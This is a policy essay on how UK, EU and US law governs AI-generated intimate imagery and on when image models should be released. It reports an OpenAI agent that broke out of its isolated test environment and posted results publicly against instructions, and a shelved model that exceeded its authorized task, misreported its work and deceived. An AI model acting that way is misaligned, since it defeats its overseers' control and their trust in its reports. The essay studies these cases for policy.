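None of the main laws on AI-made sexual images in the UK, the European Union or the United States sets a maximum failure rate that image models must meet before release. Some require companies to assess the risks before changing a service. Others ban particular tools or images, or require platforms to remove material after someone posts it. The EU's ban on tools that make non-consensual intimate imagery comes closest to a robustness requirement, and it took effect only on December 2, 2026.

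Grok's image editing raised all of these issues. X added a risky function to its social network, xAI supplied a tool that undressed people in photos, and X hosted the resulting images. A developer that makes an image model but runs no platform avoids many of the duties that applied to X. Where the table lists two amounts for a UK or EU penalty, large companies face the higher one.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | Open-weight developers | Robustness standard | Maximum penalty |
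|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Services where users share content, search services, pornography publishers | Assess risks before a significant change, limit and remove illegal content | Only if they run such a service | None | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Digital Services Act (EU), strictest duties | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess risks every year and before deploying a critical function, then reduce them | Only if they run such a service | No fixed level | 6% of worldwide turnover |
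| AI Act (EU), ban on intimate imagery and CSAM tools | Developers, and people who use a system for this purpose | Do not release a system without adequate safeguards | Yes | Safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act (EU), most capable general models | Developers | Test for large-scale risks and reduce them | Yes | No fixed level | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
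| Take It Down Act (US) | People who publish intimate images, platforms that host user content | Remove reported images within 48 hours | Only if they run such a platform | None | Prison for publishers, civil penalties for platforms |

### The UK's duty to assess a change first

Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation of X on January 12 and listed the duties it would examine (Ofcom, 2026). X had to assess the risk that people in the UK would see illegal content, and to update that assessment before making any significant change to its service. It also had to take appropriate steps to keep people from seeing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and to remove illegal content swiftly after learning of it.

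The duty to update the assessment is the closest UK law comes to requiring tests before release. Letting anyone edit a stranger's photo and publish the result in the same thread looks like a significant change, although Ofcom has yet to rule on that. But the duty requires only an assessment, and the Act sets no level of robustness that the new feature must reach. A company could assess a feature carefully, launch it, and still find that users get past its filters. It would then have to show that it had taken appropriate steps to protect people.

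Many image models fall outside these duties. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (February 3, 2026) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. When the Act does cover a chatbot, it generally applies to a picture made without a web search only if other users can see the picture or the picture is pornographic. For pornography, the duty is to check users' ages.

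Ofcom therefore could not investigate how Grok's standalone service created illegal images. It did not open a case against xAI, though it was still considering one over age checks. It had already fined an AI nudification site under the Act, but for lacking robust age checks rather than for creating the images. By the reasoning that applied to Grok, a developer who only publishes a model's files would have no duty to assess them first. A website where users exchange such files could still count as a service for sharing content.

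Criminal law covers part of this gap by punishing users. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one, was already illegal in the UK. Since February 6, 2026, it has also been illegal to create such an image or ask someone to create it. The offense gives people a reason not to misuse a model, but it does not set a standard for how well the developer's safeguards must work.

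### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation three days later. When X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people, Ofcom welcomed the change but kept investigating to find out what had gone wrong.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a separate investigation on February 3. It covers how Grok was developed and deployed, including whether X and xAI had appropriate safeguards against harmful pictures made from people's personal data. The regulator can therefore examine the image model itself, which Ofcom largely cannot.

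On October 14, Ofcom said its case had reached the stage of deciding whether X had met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X then changed its systems, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and X's handling of complaints, while continuing to monitor the age checks.

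The same article mentions new restrictions on Grok and a finding that it still made sexualized images of people, even when users said those people had not consented. The finding appears to be from Reuters, not Ofcom, because the article credits it to Reuters and it closely resembles the results of tests that Reuters journalists ran in January.

Ofcom does not appear to have announced a decision by early December, nearly eleven months after it opened the case. Before it can find that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. If it then finds a breach, it can fine X and order it to change its service or remedy the harm.

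In serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment providers or advertisers withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that Ofcom can start this process only while a breach is continuing. Ofcom may therefore be unable to seek such an order against a company that restricts a dangerous feature after a scandal, even if the company could easily restore the feature later.

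Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom demand temporary action in urgent cases. Such a power might have mattered in January, since Grok posted its 4.4 million images in nine days, all before the formal investigation began. But Ofcom would have needed to use it within days of the first reports.

### The EU's rules for very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess the risks from their services at least once a year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

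The European Commission opened its case on Grok on January 26, 2026, partly to determine whether X assessed Grok's functions before deploying them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. She argues that X should have included it because, depending on the version, Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system.

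The reports' treatment of CSAM was also weak. One called it a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread on X as a low risk that the company's controls already managed. X's discussion of protecting minors focused mostly on checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform. That approach leaves out children who have never used X but appear in photos uploaded there.

These omissions show a weakness in any rule that relies on companies to assess themselves. A platform can leave a feature out of its report or rate a risk as low without testing it, and the regulator may discover the mistake only after people have been harmed. Vergnolle wants the Commission to make clear that platforms cannot exclude integrated services at will.

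The Commission can treat a poor assessment as a breach in itself. On December 3, 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta did not adequately assess the risk of scam advertisements or take effective measures against them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had opened those proceedings in April 2024. At that pace, the Grok case, which was still open in early December, would reach a preliminary finding in about September 2028, although the two cases differ and Grok's could move faster.

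The Commission has also placed ChatGPT under the extra rules for very large services, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. A developer of a major image generator can therefore face these duties directly, although how far they cover ChatGPT's images depends on which functions the Commission designated. Small nudify sites and developers who only publish model files do not have enough users on their own platforms to qualify.

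### Europe's ban on tools that undress people

The EU's AI Act covers these smaller developers too. As amended, it applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new ban comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

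The ban concerns AI systems that make realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers CSAM. A developer breaks either ban by releasing a system in one of two situations:

- Making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

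A dedicated nudify app meets the first description. A general image model's status under the law depends on its safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list examples in the law's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles. These include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, and detecting abuse. Parliament and Council consider such measures adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

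Developers must also anticipate reasonably foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, so a filter that blocked every direct request but failed against simple rewording could be inadequate. The law does not prescribe a particular test before release, but a developer would struggle to show that its safeguards work without testing them against people trying to defeat them. The developer decides whether it complies, without needing a regulator's approval first, and faces a penalty if it is wrong.

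"Reliably" has no numerical threshold. If an attack using photos of real people succeeded 3.27% of the time, the rate RISE achieved for nudity on GPT-Image-2, a regulator might call the outcome reproducible. OpenAI could reply that its safeguards matched the best available.

Comparing products could help settle such disputes. The refusals that Reuters got from Grok's rivals in January are strong evidence that Grok's safeguards were below the state of the art. Comparisons are less useful when every product fails, because matching the best available safeguards might still leave people poorly protected.

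The duty to correct misuse continues after release. Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce nude deepfakes. If a similar case arose in the EU now, a regulator could ask whether blocking one technique was an adequate correction when a related one still worked.

### Sexualized pictures outside the ban

The ban is narrower than much of the public concern about Grok. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activities. Many of the 3 million sexualized images estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate might therefore fall outside the ban, and Grok's compliance with requests in Reuters' tests would not by itself prove a violation.

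The law also exempts cartoonish depictions, and edits to existing intimate material that do not increase the exposure or change the sexual activity shown. Developers may still build systems that can make nude pictures, and may offer that capability to people who have the depicted person's consent. A system intended for that purpose needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The European Parliament and Council say these limits protect people without interfering too much with freedom of expression and business. The ban does not cover violence, hate or political deception.

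Other laws may cover pictures that this one leaves out. The UK's definition of an intimate image, for example, can include a person wearing only underwear. A developer offering the same image model in both places may therefore have to prevent more kinds of picture in the UK, even though the Online Safety Act is less specific about how safeguards must work.

### Open-weight models under the ban

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but the exemption does not cover banned systems. Under the recitals, however, the corrective measures a developer takes when people get around its system's safeguards must be reasonable for the way the system was released, such as open source.

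That allowance applies to corrections after release, so it gives open-weight developers little excuse for weak safeguards at launch. The law's strictness will depend on what counts as a significant technical modification. For example, many Stable Diffusion users switched off its output classifier. If regulators consider that a minor change, a removable classifier could not make such a model compliant, and the developer would need safeguards inside the model. If they consider further training a major change, the person who trains an add-on for abuse images would be responsible for the result, and the original developer might not be.

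*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of European politicians, recommends that the rules cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which link a person's profile to nudify tools. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can comment on the Commission's draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect. Until the final version appears, open-weight developers have to interpret the standard largely for themselves.

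### Enforcing the ban

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share responsibility for enforcement, and anyone can submit a complaint. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, writes that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts and larger ones the higher. A start-up with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €140,000, and a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

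A small nudify site might accept that risk, especially if it operates from outside the EU. One day after the ban took effect, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge whether the law works. The Commission has started with the services that help people find these tools, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to limit access.

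Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new law when it could have enforced the Digital Services Act more strictly. Her argument is strongest for X, which already had a duty to assess and reduce the risks of its service. It is weaker for small sites and for developers that run no very large platform, because the older law's strictest duties never applied to them. Even for X, the new ban adds a rule about the image tool itself, but the ban will have little effect if regulators take years to decide each case.

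A related AI Act rule requires developers to give AI-made pictures a machine-readable mark. Since December 2 it has also covered systems that reached the EU market before August 2. Marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, according to the standard Jarovsky quotes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover. An invisible watermark could satisfy this rule.

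### Testing duties for the most capable models

The AI Act requires some developers to attack their own models. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

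The threshold covers the largest chat models, some of which also generate images. Training Stable Diffusion took far less computing power, so a specialized image model can cause serious harm without being subject to Article 55. Article 55 still applies to models above the threshold if their files are published.

Article 55 also leaves developers much freedom over what to test. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models names four risks that developers must always examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Intimate imagery is not one of them, although developers must also look for other large-scale risks. A company could do extensive adversarial testing under Article 55 without measuring how often its model undresses people in photos. The law sets no maximum attack success rate for any of these risks.

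### Removing pictures after publication

Removal rules apply only after someone has published an AI-generated image. Shultz and colleagues report that new rules in the US and the UK require platforms to remove AI-made intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. In September, Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

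A deadline helps only if someone finds the picture and reports it. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. The 50 include members whose profiles appeared beside nudify tools or whose names remained in search results. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online.

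The researchers found most of the harm on small sites, many of them outside the EU, where the strictest platform duties do not apply. They want search engines, app stores, payment companies and web hosts to do more to cut off these sites. They also want regulators to judge success by how much abuse they prevent, not by how many pictures platforms remove.

### United States

The main US federal law on intimate deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, deals with publication. The act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host user content have had to remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade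 Commission can seek civil penalties from platforms that do not comply.

The Act sets no standard for image models. X has to remove a reported deepfake, but an app that shows its pictures only to the person who requested them does not, because it is not mainly a place for sharing content. A developer who publishes model files has no removal duty either. Like the EU ban, the Act focuses on nudity and sexual conduct, so it would usually not cover an unwanted picture of someone in a bikini.

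States have gone further in some respects. Most have laws against intimate deepfakes, and state attorneys general can act against developers as well as the people who share the images. California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI on January 14, 2026, and two days later sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. California moved far more quickly than Ofcom or the Commission, but it acted after the surge.

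California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, also requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, including a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Intimate imagery does not fit that definition, however many people it affects, so a company could comply without testing for it.

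A 2023 federal executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and did not require them to pass. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That year, Congress passed no general requirement to test image models before release, and the Take It Down Act left developers to decide whether to test.

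## Arguments for waiting and for releasing with monitoring

The main laws set no maximum failure rate for image models, so developers still largely decide for themselves when a model is ready for the public. Most advice to them fits one of four positions: wait until tests show that the safeguards are robust, release once the model meets a stated threshold, release in stages and fix flaws found during use, or publish the model's files because open access is worth the risk.

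The two positions overlap because there are degrees of release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, where only the developer can use the system; staged release; hosted apps; programming interfaces; downloadable files; and fully open, where the developer also publishes the other components, including the training data. Outsiders can study an open system more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over misuse. A developer can release at one level while waiting at another, for example by offering an app but withholding the files.

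### Waiting until tests show robustness

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that advocates for responsible AI, has called for "robust pre-deployment testing" before models cause substantial harm to the public. She was responding to evidence that people could easily bypass ChatGPT's text safeguards, but her argument applies equally to images.

The child-protection group Thorn gives a strong reason for applying it to image models. Safer by Thorn accepts that launching fast and fixing problems later might be reasonable when a bug only causes inconvenience. A sexual picture of a child is different, because copies can spread beyond the reach of takedown requests before the developer reacts. In Thorn's survey of teenagers, one in 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. The survey shows that AI tools have already harmed many young people, but not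 how many cases better testing would have prevented.

The usual reply is that nobody can make a system unbreakable. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, calls the problem "a game of cat and mouse" because more sophisticated workarounds often follow stronger protections, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). If developers had to wait until no attack worked, they would never release anything.

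That reply refutes a demand for perfection, which neither West nor Thorn makes. But it shows what their position lacks, which is a standard for how much robustness is enough. Without one, a developer could run a few tests, release the model regardless of the results, and claim to have followed their advice.

### Releasing once a model meets a threshold

People who favor thresholds want to decide what counts as safe enough before testing starts. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST*, a submission to the US standards agency from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, recommends considering minimum criteria for unacceptable risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* explains that current methods of measuring and reducing risk are imperfect, so someone has to decide when they are "good enough," and that companies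 can mostly rely on their own judgment.

A regulator could set a two-part threshold for image models. For example, using invented limits, it could require that a model comply with no more than one in 10,000 direct requests to undress a real person, and that skilled testers with 5,000 attempts find no method that works on more than 1% of new photos. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets the first requirement, a developer would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. A large company could run that test with photos of consenting volunteers, and it would not have to prove that failure was impossible.

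Any exact limit on the failure rate is partly arbitrary, but so is an unstated one. OpenAI accepted some level of failure when it released Images 2.5 with a measured failure rate above 1% on difficult prompts. If OpenAI had published its limit in advance, outsiders could have challenged it.

A more serious problem is that developers can meet a threshold by choosing easy prompts or a lenient judge. The threshold therefore has to specify the test as well as the limit, and someone other than the developer should choose the prompts. It also has to apply after launch, because a new attack can push a model over the limit after it has passed.

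OpenAI already uses thresholds for some severe risks, but they do not cover most prohibited images. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk using nearly the same thresholds for deaths and damage as California's law, so it too leaves out intimate imagery.

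In one respect, a threshold is easier to set for intimate imagery than for biological weapons. In its 2024 submission to the standards agency, OpenAI said it was not yet clear how much extra access to information would significantly raise the risk of a biological attack. An intimate picture made without consent is already a violation, so the failure rate is a much more direct measure of harm.

### Releasing in stages and repairing flaws in use

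The case for gradual release is that real use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this with the company's experience of an AI agent that works on its own for long periods. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI told the agent to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, following the benchmark's instructions.

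OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behavior. After this and similar incidents, the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behavior, so developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause.

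Public use can also reveal problems quickly. Solaiman gives the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta released with a public demonstration in 2022. Meta withdrew the demonstration within three days because people had pointed out risks such as disinformation.

OpenAI's experience is good evidence that tests before release are incomplete. It is weaker evidence for releasing an image model to the public, because OpenAI found the agent's failures while only a limited group inside the company had access, which is closer to an extended test than to a public release.

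The same episode shows that a repair cannot undo copying that has already happened. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the agent's method, and six later record-setting entries on the benchmark cited it. That copying was harmless, but if the agent had posted an intimate picture, closing the post would have left copies in circulation.

The people harmed by flaws in a released image model are often not the ones who benefit from its release. Users get a new product and the developer learns from mistakes, but a person whose photo a stranger uploads has not agreed to the risk. Many new products put bystanders at some risk, and makers are usually expected to remove foreseeable dangers first. Fixing a flaw after release is therefore easier to defend if nobody could reasonably have predicted it than if three plain requests would have exposed it.

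Developers can reduce the problem by choosing what users can do at each stage. An early stage could allow pictures of invented people and edits to photos of volunteers, but not edits to photos of anyone else. The developer would still learn how well the filters worked, but less about how users treat strangers.

A staged release also needs enough time and security to be useful. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the model files, but someone leaked them 12 days into that stage.

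### Publishing the model's files

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for open-weight release. Several of the 25 researchers who wrote it worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the paper also sets out the risks.

Their first argument is that open models give users more power, because people who download one can change its behavior to suit their own needs and values, whereas the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do. Companies can also adapt an open model without sending private data to its developer, and open models reduce the risk that thousands of products share one model's flaws.

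Outside scrutiny is the benefit most relevant to safety. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and remove its filters. They can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire old versions. Image-safety researchers had the files for Stable Diffusion and its add-ons, so they could compare the model with and without its classifier, erase concepts from it, and study abusive add-ons without generating pictures. Auditors of ChatGPT and Grok, who lacked such access, often could not tell which safeguard had failed.

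A developer could get some of these benefits by giving private access to researchers it selects, but it might leave out critics. Even a developer acting in good faith can choose badly. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn that selecting by area of expertise may exclude people who would have made unforeseen contributions.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a model's files is irreversible. They want people to compare each model's dangers with the dangers that already exist, and they do not conclude that every model should be open.

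### When similar tools already exist

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already cause with other tools. A common argument for release is that this risk is low when anyone can get the same result elsewhere, so withholding the model would prevent little harm.

OpenAI measured marginal risk in a study of biological threats described in its 2024 submission. Half the participants, chosen at random, used the internet and other non-AI sources, while the other half also had GPT-4. GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift," too small to be conclusive. Researchers could test an image model similarly by asking two groups to change a volunteer's outfit in a photo, one using only existing tools and the other also using the new model. The differences in success rate and time would show how much easier the new model made this kind of edit.

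Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the harm.
5. Consider how easily defenses could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Their preliminary analysis found a low marginal risk for one use of open models in cyberattacks, but a "considerable" marginal risk for non-consensual intimate imagery. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older methods to make more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Open image models still made the problem worse, because users could tailor a model to a particular person and share it with people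 who had no technical skill.

Solaiman and colleagues argue that the effects of a release depend on the cost and skill needed to use a model as well as on whether it is available. The existence of another tool is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a release unless that tool is equally easy to use. In early 2025, running the large language model Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least $200,000 worth of processors. Many image models, by contrast, run on a laptop or phone, and apps built on them remove most of the remaining difficulty. Among the young people in Thorn's research who admitted making deepfake nudes of others, 70% had downloaded the apps they used from their device's app store.

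Reach matters too, as X showed when it let Grok publish edited photos under the victims' own posts.

Comparing each release only with the latest rival model can also hide a growing total. If ten successive models each increased the number of abusive pictures by 10%, every developer could describe its own contribution as small, but the total would be about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Assessments also need to compare each release with a fixed starting point.

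Kamachee and Casper (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, give another reason to think that one more release can make a difference. They attribute the harm from AI-made intimate imagery mainly to a small number of models whose developers trained them on web data containing pornography, published the model files, and added too few safeguards. Similarly, by 2025 a few open-weight models had come to dominate the production of such videos. If a few models account for most of the abuse, the choices of a few developers matter greatly. They accept that no defense for open models is perfect, but argue that better risk management would substantially affect how easy this abuse is in the future.

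The argument from existing tools is still partly right. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people will keep misusing the image models they already have, however well developers protect new ones. A delay can therefore prevent only the harm that the new model would add.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it neither weighs benefits against risks nor counts the cost of not releasing. A simple calculation can include both. Delay is worthwhile when

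*H × N × R × T > B × D*,

where

- *H* is the harm from one prohibited picture,
- *N* is the number of pictures people make each week,
- *R* is the reduction in the violation rate that the extra testing and repairs would achieve,
- *T* is the number of weeks the flaw would otherwise have lasted,
- *B* is the product's benefit per week, and
- *D* is the length of the delay in weeks.

The left side is the harm the delay prevents, and the right side is the benefit people lose while they wait. The following example uses invented numbers and measures harm and benefit in the same points. Its two releases differ only in how long the flaw lasts.

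| | Hosted service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per prohibited picture | 50 points | 50 points |
| Pictures per week | 10 million | 10 million |
| Reduction in violation rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weeks the flaw would have lasted | 2 | 156 |
| **Harm prevented** | **100,000 points** | **7.8 million points** |
| Benefit per week | 100,000 points | 100,000 points |
| Weeks of delay | 4 | 4 |
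| **Benefit lost** | **400,000 points** | **400,000 points** |

With these numbers, the developer of the hosted service should release now and repair the flaw in two weeks, while the developer of the open-weight model should wait. Releasing now and waiting break even if the flaw lasts eight weeks. Hosting a model doesn't guarantee a repair within that time. OpenAI's repairs after Mindgard's report took up to seven weeks and were still incomplete.

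OpenAI has treated open-weight release as the more serious step. In July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," chief executive Sam Altman wrote, according to AI News. The same is true of image models.

Other assumptions can reverse the results. The hosted service should also wait if one prohibited picture does more than 200 points of harm, or if users already have an older version that is nearly as good. In the second case, users lose only the improvement during the delay. If the improvement is worth 20,000 points a week, waiting four weeks forgoes 80,000 points of benefit and prevents 100,000 points of harm.

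For the open-weight model, the result depends on whether the improved safeguards stay in place after release. If people who remove or retrain them would make 95% of the prohibited pictures anyway, delaying release for another month of testing prevents only 390,000 points of harm and is no longer worthwhile.

The calculation can also account for marginal risk. If people would have made three-quarters of the pictures with other tools, waiting prevents only a quarter of the harm. In the original example, this lowers the figure from 7.8 million to 1.95 million, which is still high enough that the open-weight developer should wait. The estimated reduction in the violation rate should also allow for the chance that more testing finds nothing.

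Nobody can measure most of these quantities well, and harm and benefit have no natural common unit. The calculation still helps show where people disagree. Two people who agree on the failure rate may disagree about release because one expects the flaw to be fixed within days and the other expects it to last for months.

### Harms that some people refuse to trade

Adding up harms and benefits allows many small conveniences to outweigh a grave injury to one person. In the example, each picture is worth 0.01 points to its user. Even if one abuse image counted as a million points of harm, 100 million ordinary pictures would offset that harm, and a service producing 4 billion pictures a week would make that many in just over four hours.

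Many people would find that conclusion unacceptable for CSAM, and assigning a larger number to the harm would only raise the number of users needed to outweigh it. They would object that other people's enjoyment, however widespread, is the wrong kind of reason for exposing a child to sexual abuse. Safer by Thorn comes close to this view when it says that reactive fixes are not enough for technology that people can misuse to harm children at scale. The law also makes no exception for abuse images from a popular or useful service.

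Taken literally, a rule against any risk of CSAM would prohibit almost every capable image model, since no test can show that the risk is zero. A more workable rule would require developers to take every effective precaution available, even if it made the product worse, and forbid them from knowingly releasing a model with an unrepaired way to produce such material. To comply, a developer might have to prevent its model from generating realistic pictures of children, or adult nudity. Developers could still weigh harms against benefits for milder content, such as fictional violence.

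### Who should test and who should decide

West argues for testing before release and calls for outside scrutiny. "Companies can't be left to do their own homework," she said. Solaiman notes that conflicts of interest can prevent a company's internal critics from publishing what they find.

*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends giving outside testers enough access, independence, expertise and resources. Independence alone is not enough. The Brennan Center, for example, was independent but had only the access that any customer has.

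The UK AI Security Institute had much deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could probe individual parts of the system. With the same access to an image model, testers could measure how much protection remained after an attacker got past the prompt filter. After Mindgard's findings in June 2026, the UK government said the institute would keep working with developers to strengthen testing before major releases.

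The people who test a model do not have to decide whether to release it. They can measure how often it undresses people in photos, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much the interests of those people should count against those of the product's users. Solaiman observes that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work at large technology companies. Defenders of open models also object to leaving such decisions to a few companies, but publishing a model's files does little for someone in a photo, because it passes the decision to whoever downloads them.

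That is a good argument for having lawmakers or regulators, who answer to people other than the product's users, set limits on intimate pictures of real people. It is weaker for political satire or historical violence, where an official limit could become censorship and it may be good for companies to have different rules.

### Competition and the decision to hold back

A developer that waits may lose users to one that does not, and if that rival has weaker safeguards, the delay could increase the total harm. Solaiman and colleagues list competitive pressure for faster deployment, wider access and less friction among the factors that affect how well developers can manage misuse. They also note that refusals and false alarms can drive users away, so the pressure affects how strict a filter is as well as when a product comes out.

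When one company delays a release over safety concerns, its rivals do not have to wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted its own measures were solid enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public. A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of the advantage of going first. OpenAI has proposed voluntary standards with other leading developers and compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Voluntary standards would not bind companies that declined to join, and those with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to join.

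Companies can delay a release despite competition. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and for telling users what it had done. Jain also said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

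This is a clear example of a developer withholding a nearly finished product after poor test results. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 had led to such a decision. The case also shows that a developer can apply a release standard without proving that a model is safe in every situation. But Jain's statement did not include a passing score, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to other models.

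OpenAI also put plans for an erotic chatbot on hold in March 2026, for reasons other than a failed test. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that employees and investors had worried about emotional dependence and about exposing minors to explicit content.

GPT-6.1 Astra was not an image model, and the decision about it may have been easier than a similar decision about image safety. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, so its customers still had a recent model to use. The flaws also threatened those customers directly, since few people want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. People depicted in AI-generated nude images are often not customers, so the developer has less commercial reason to delay a release to protect them.
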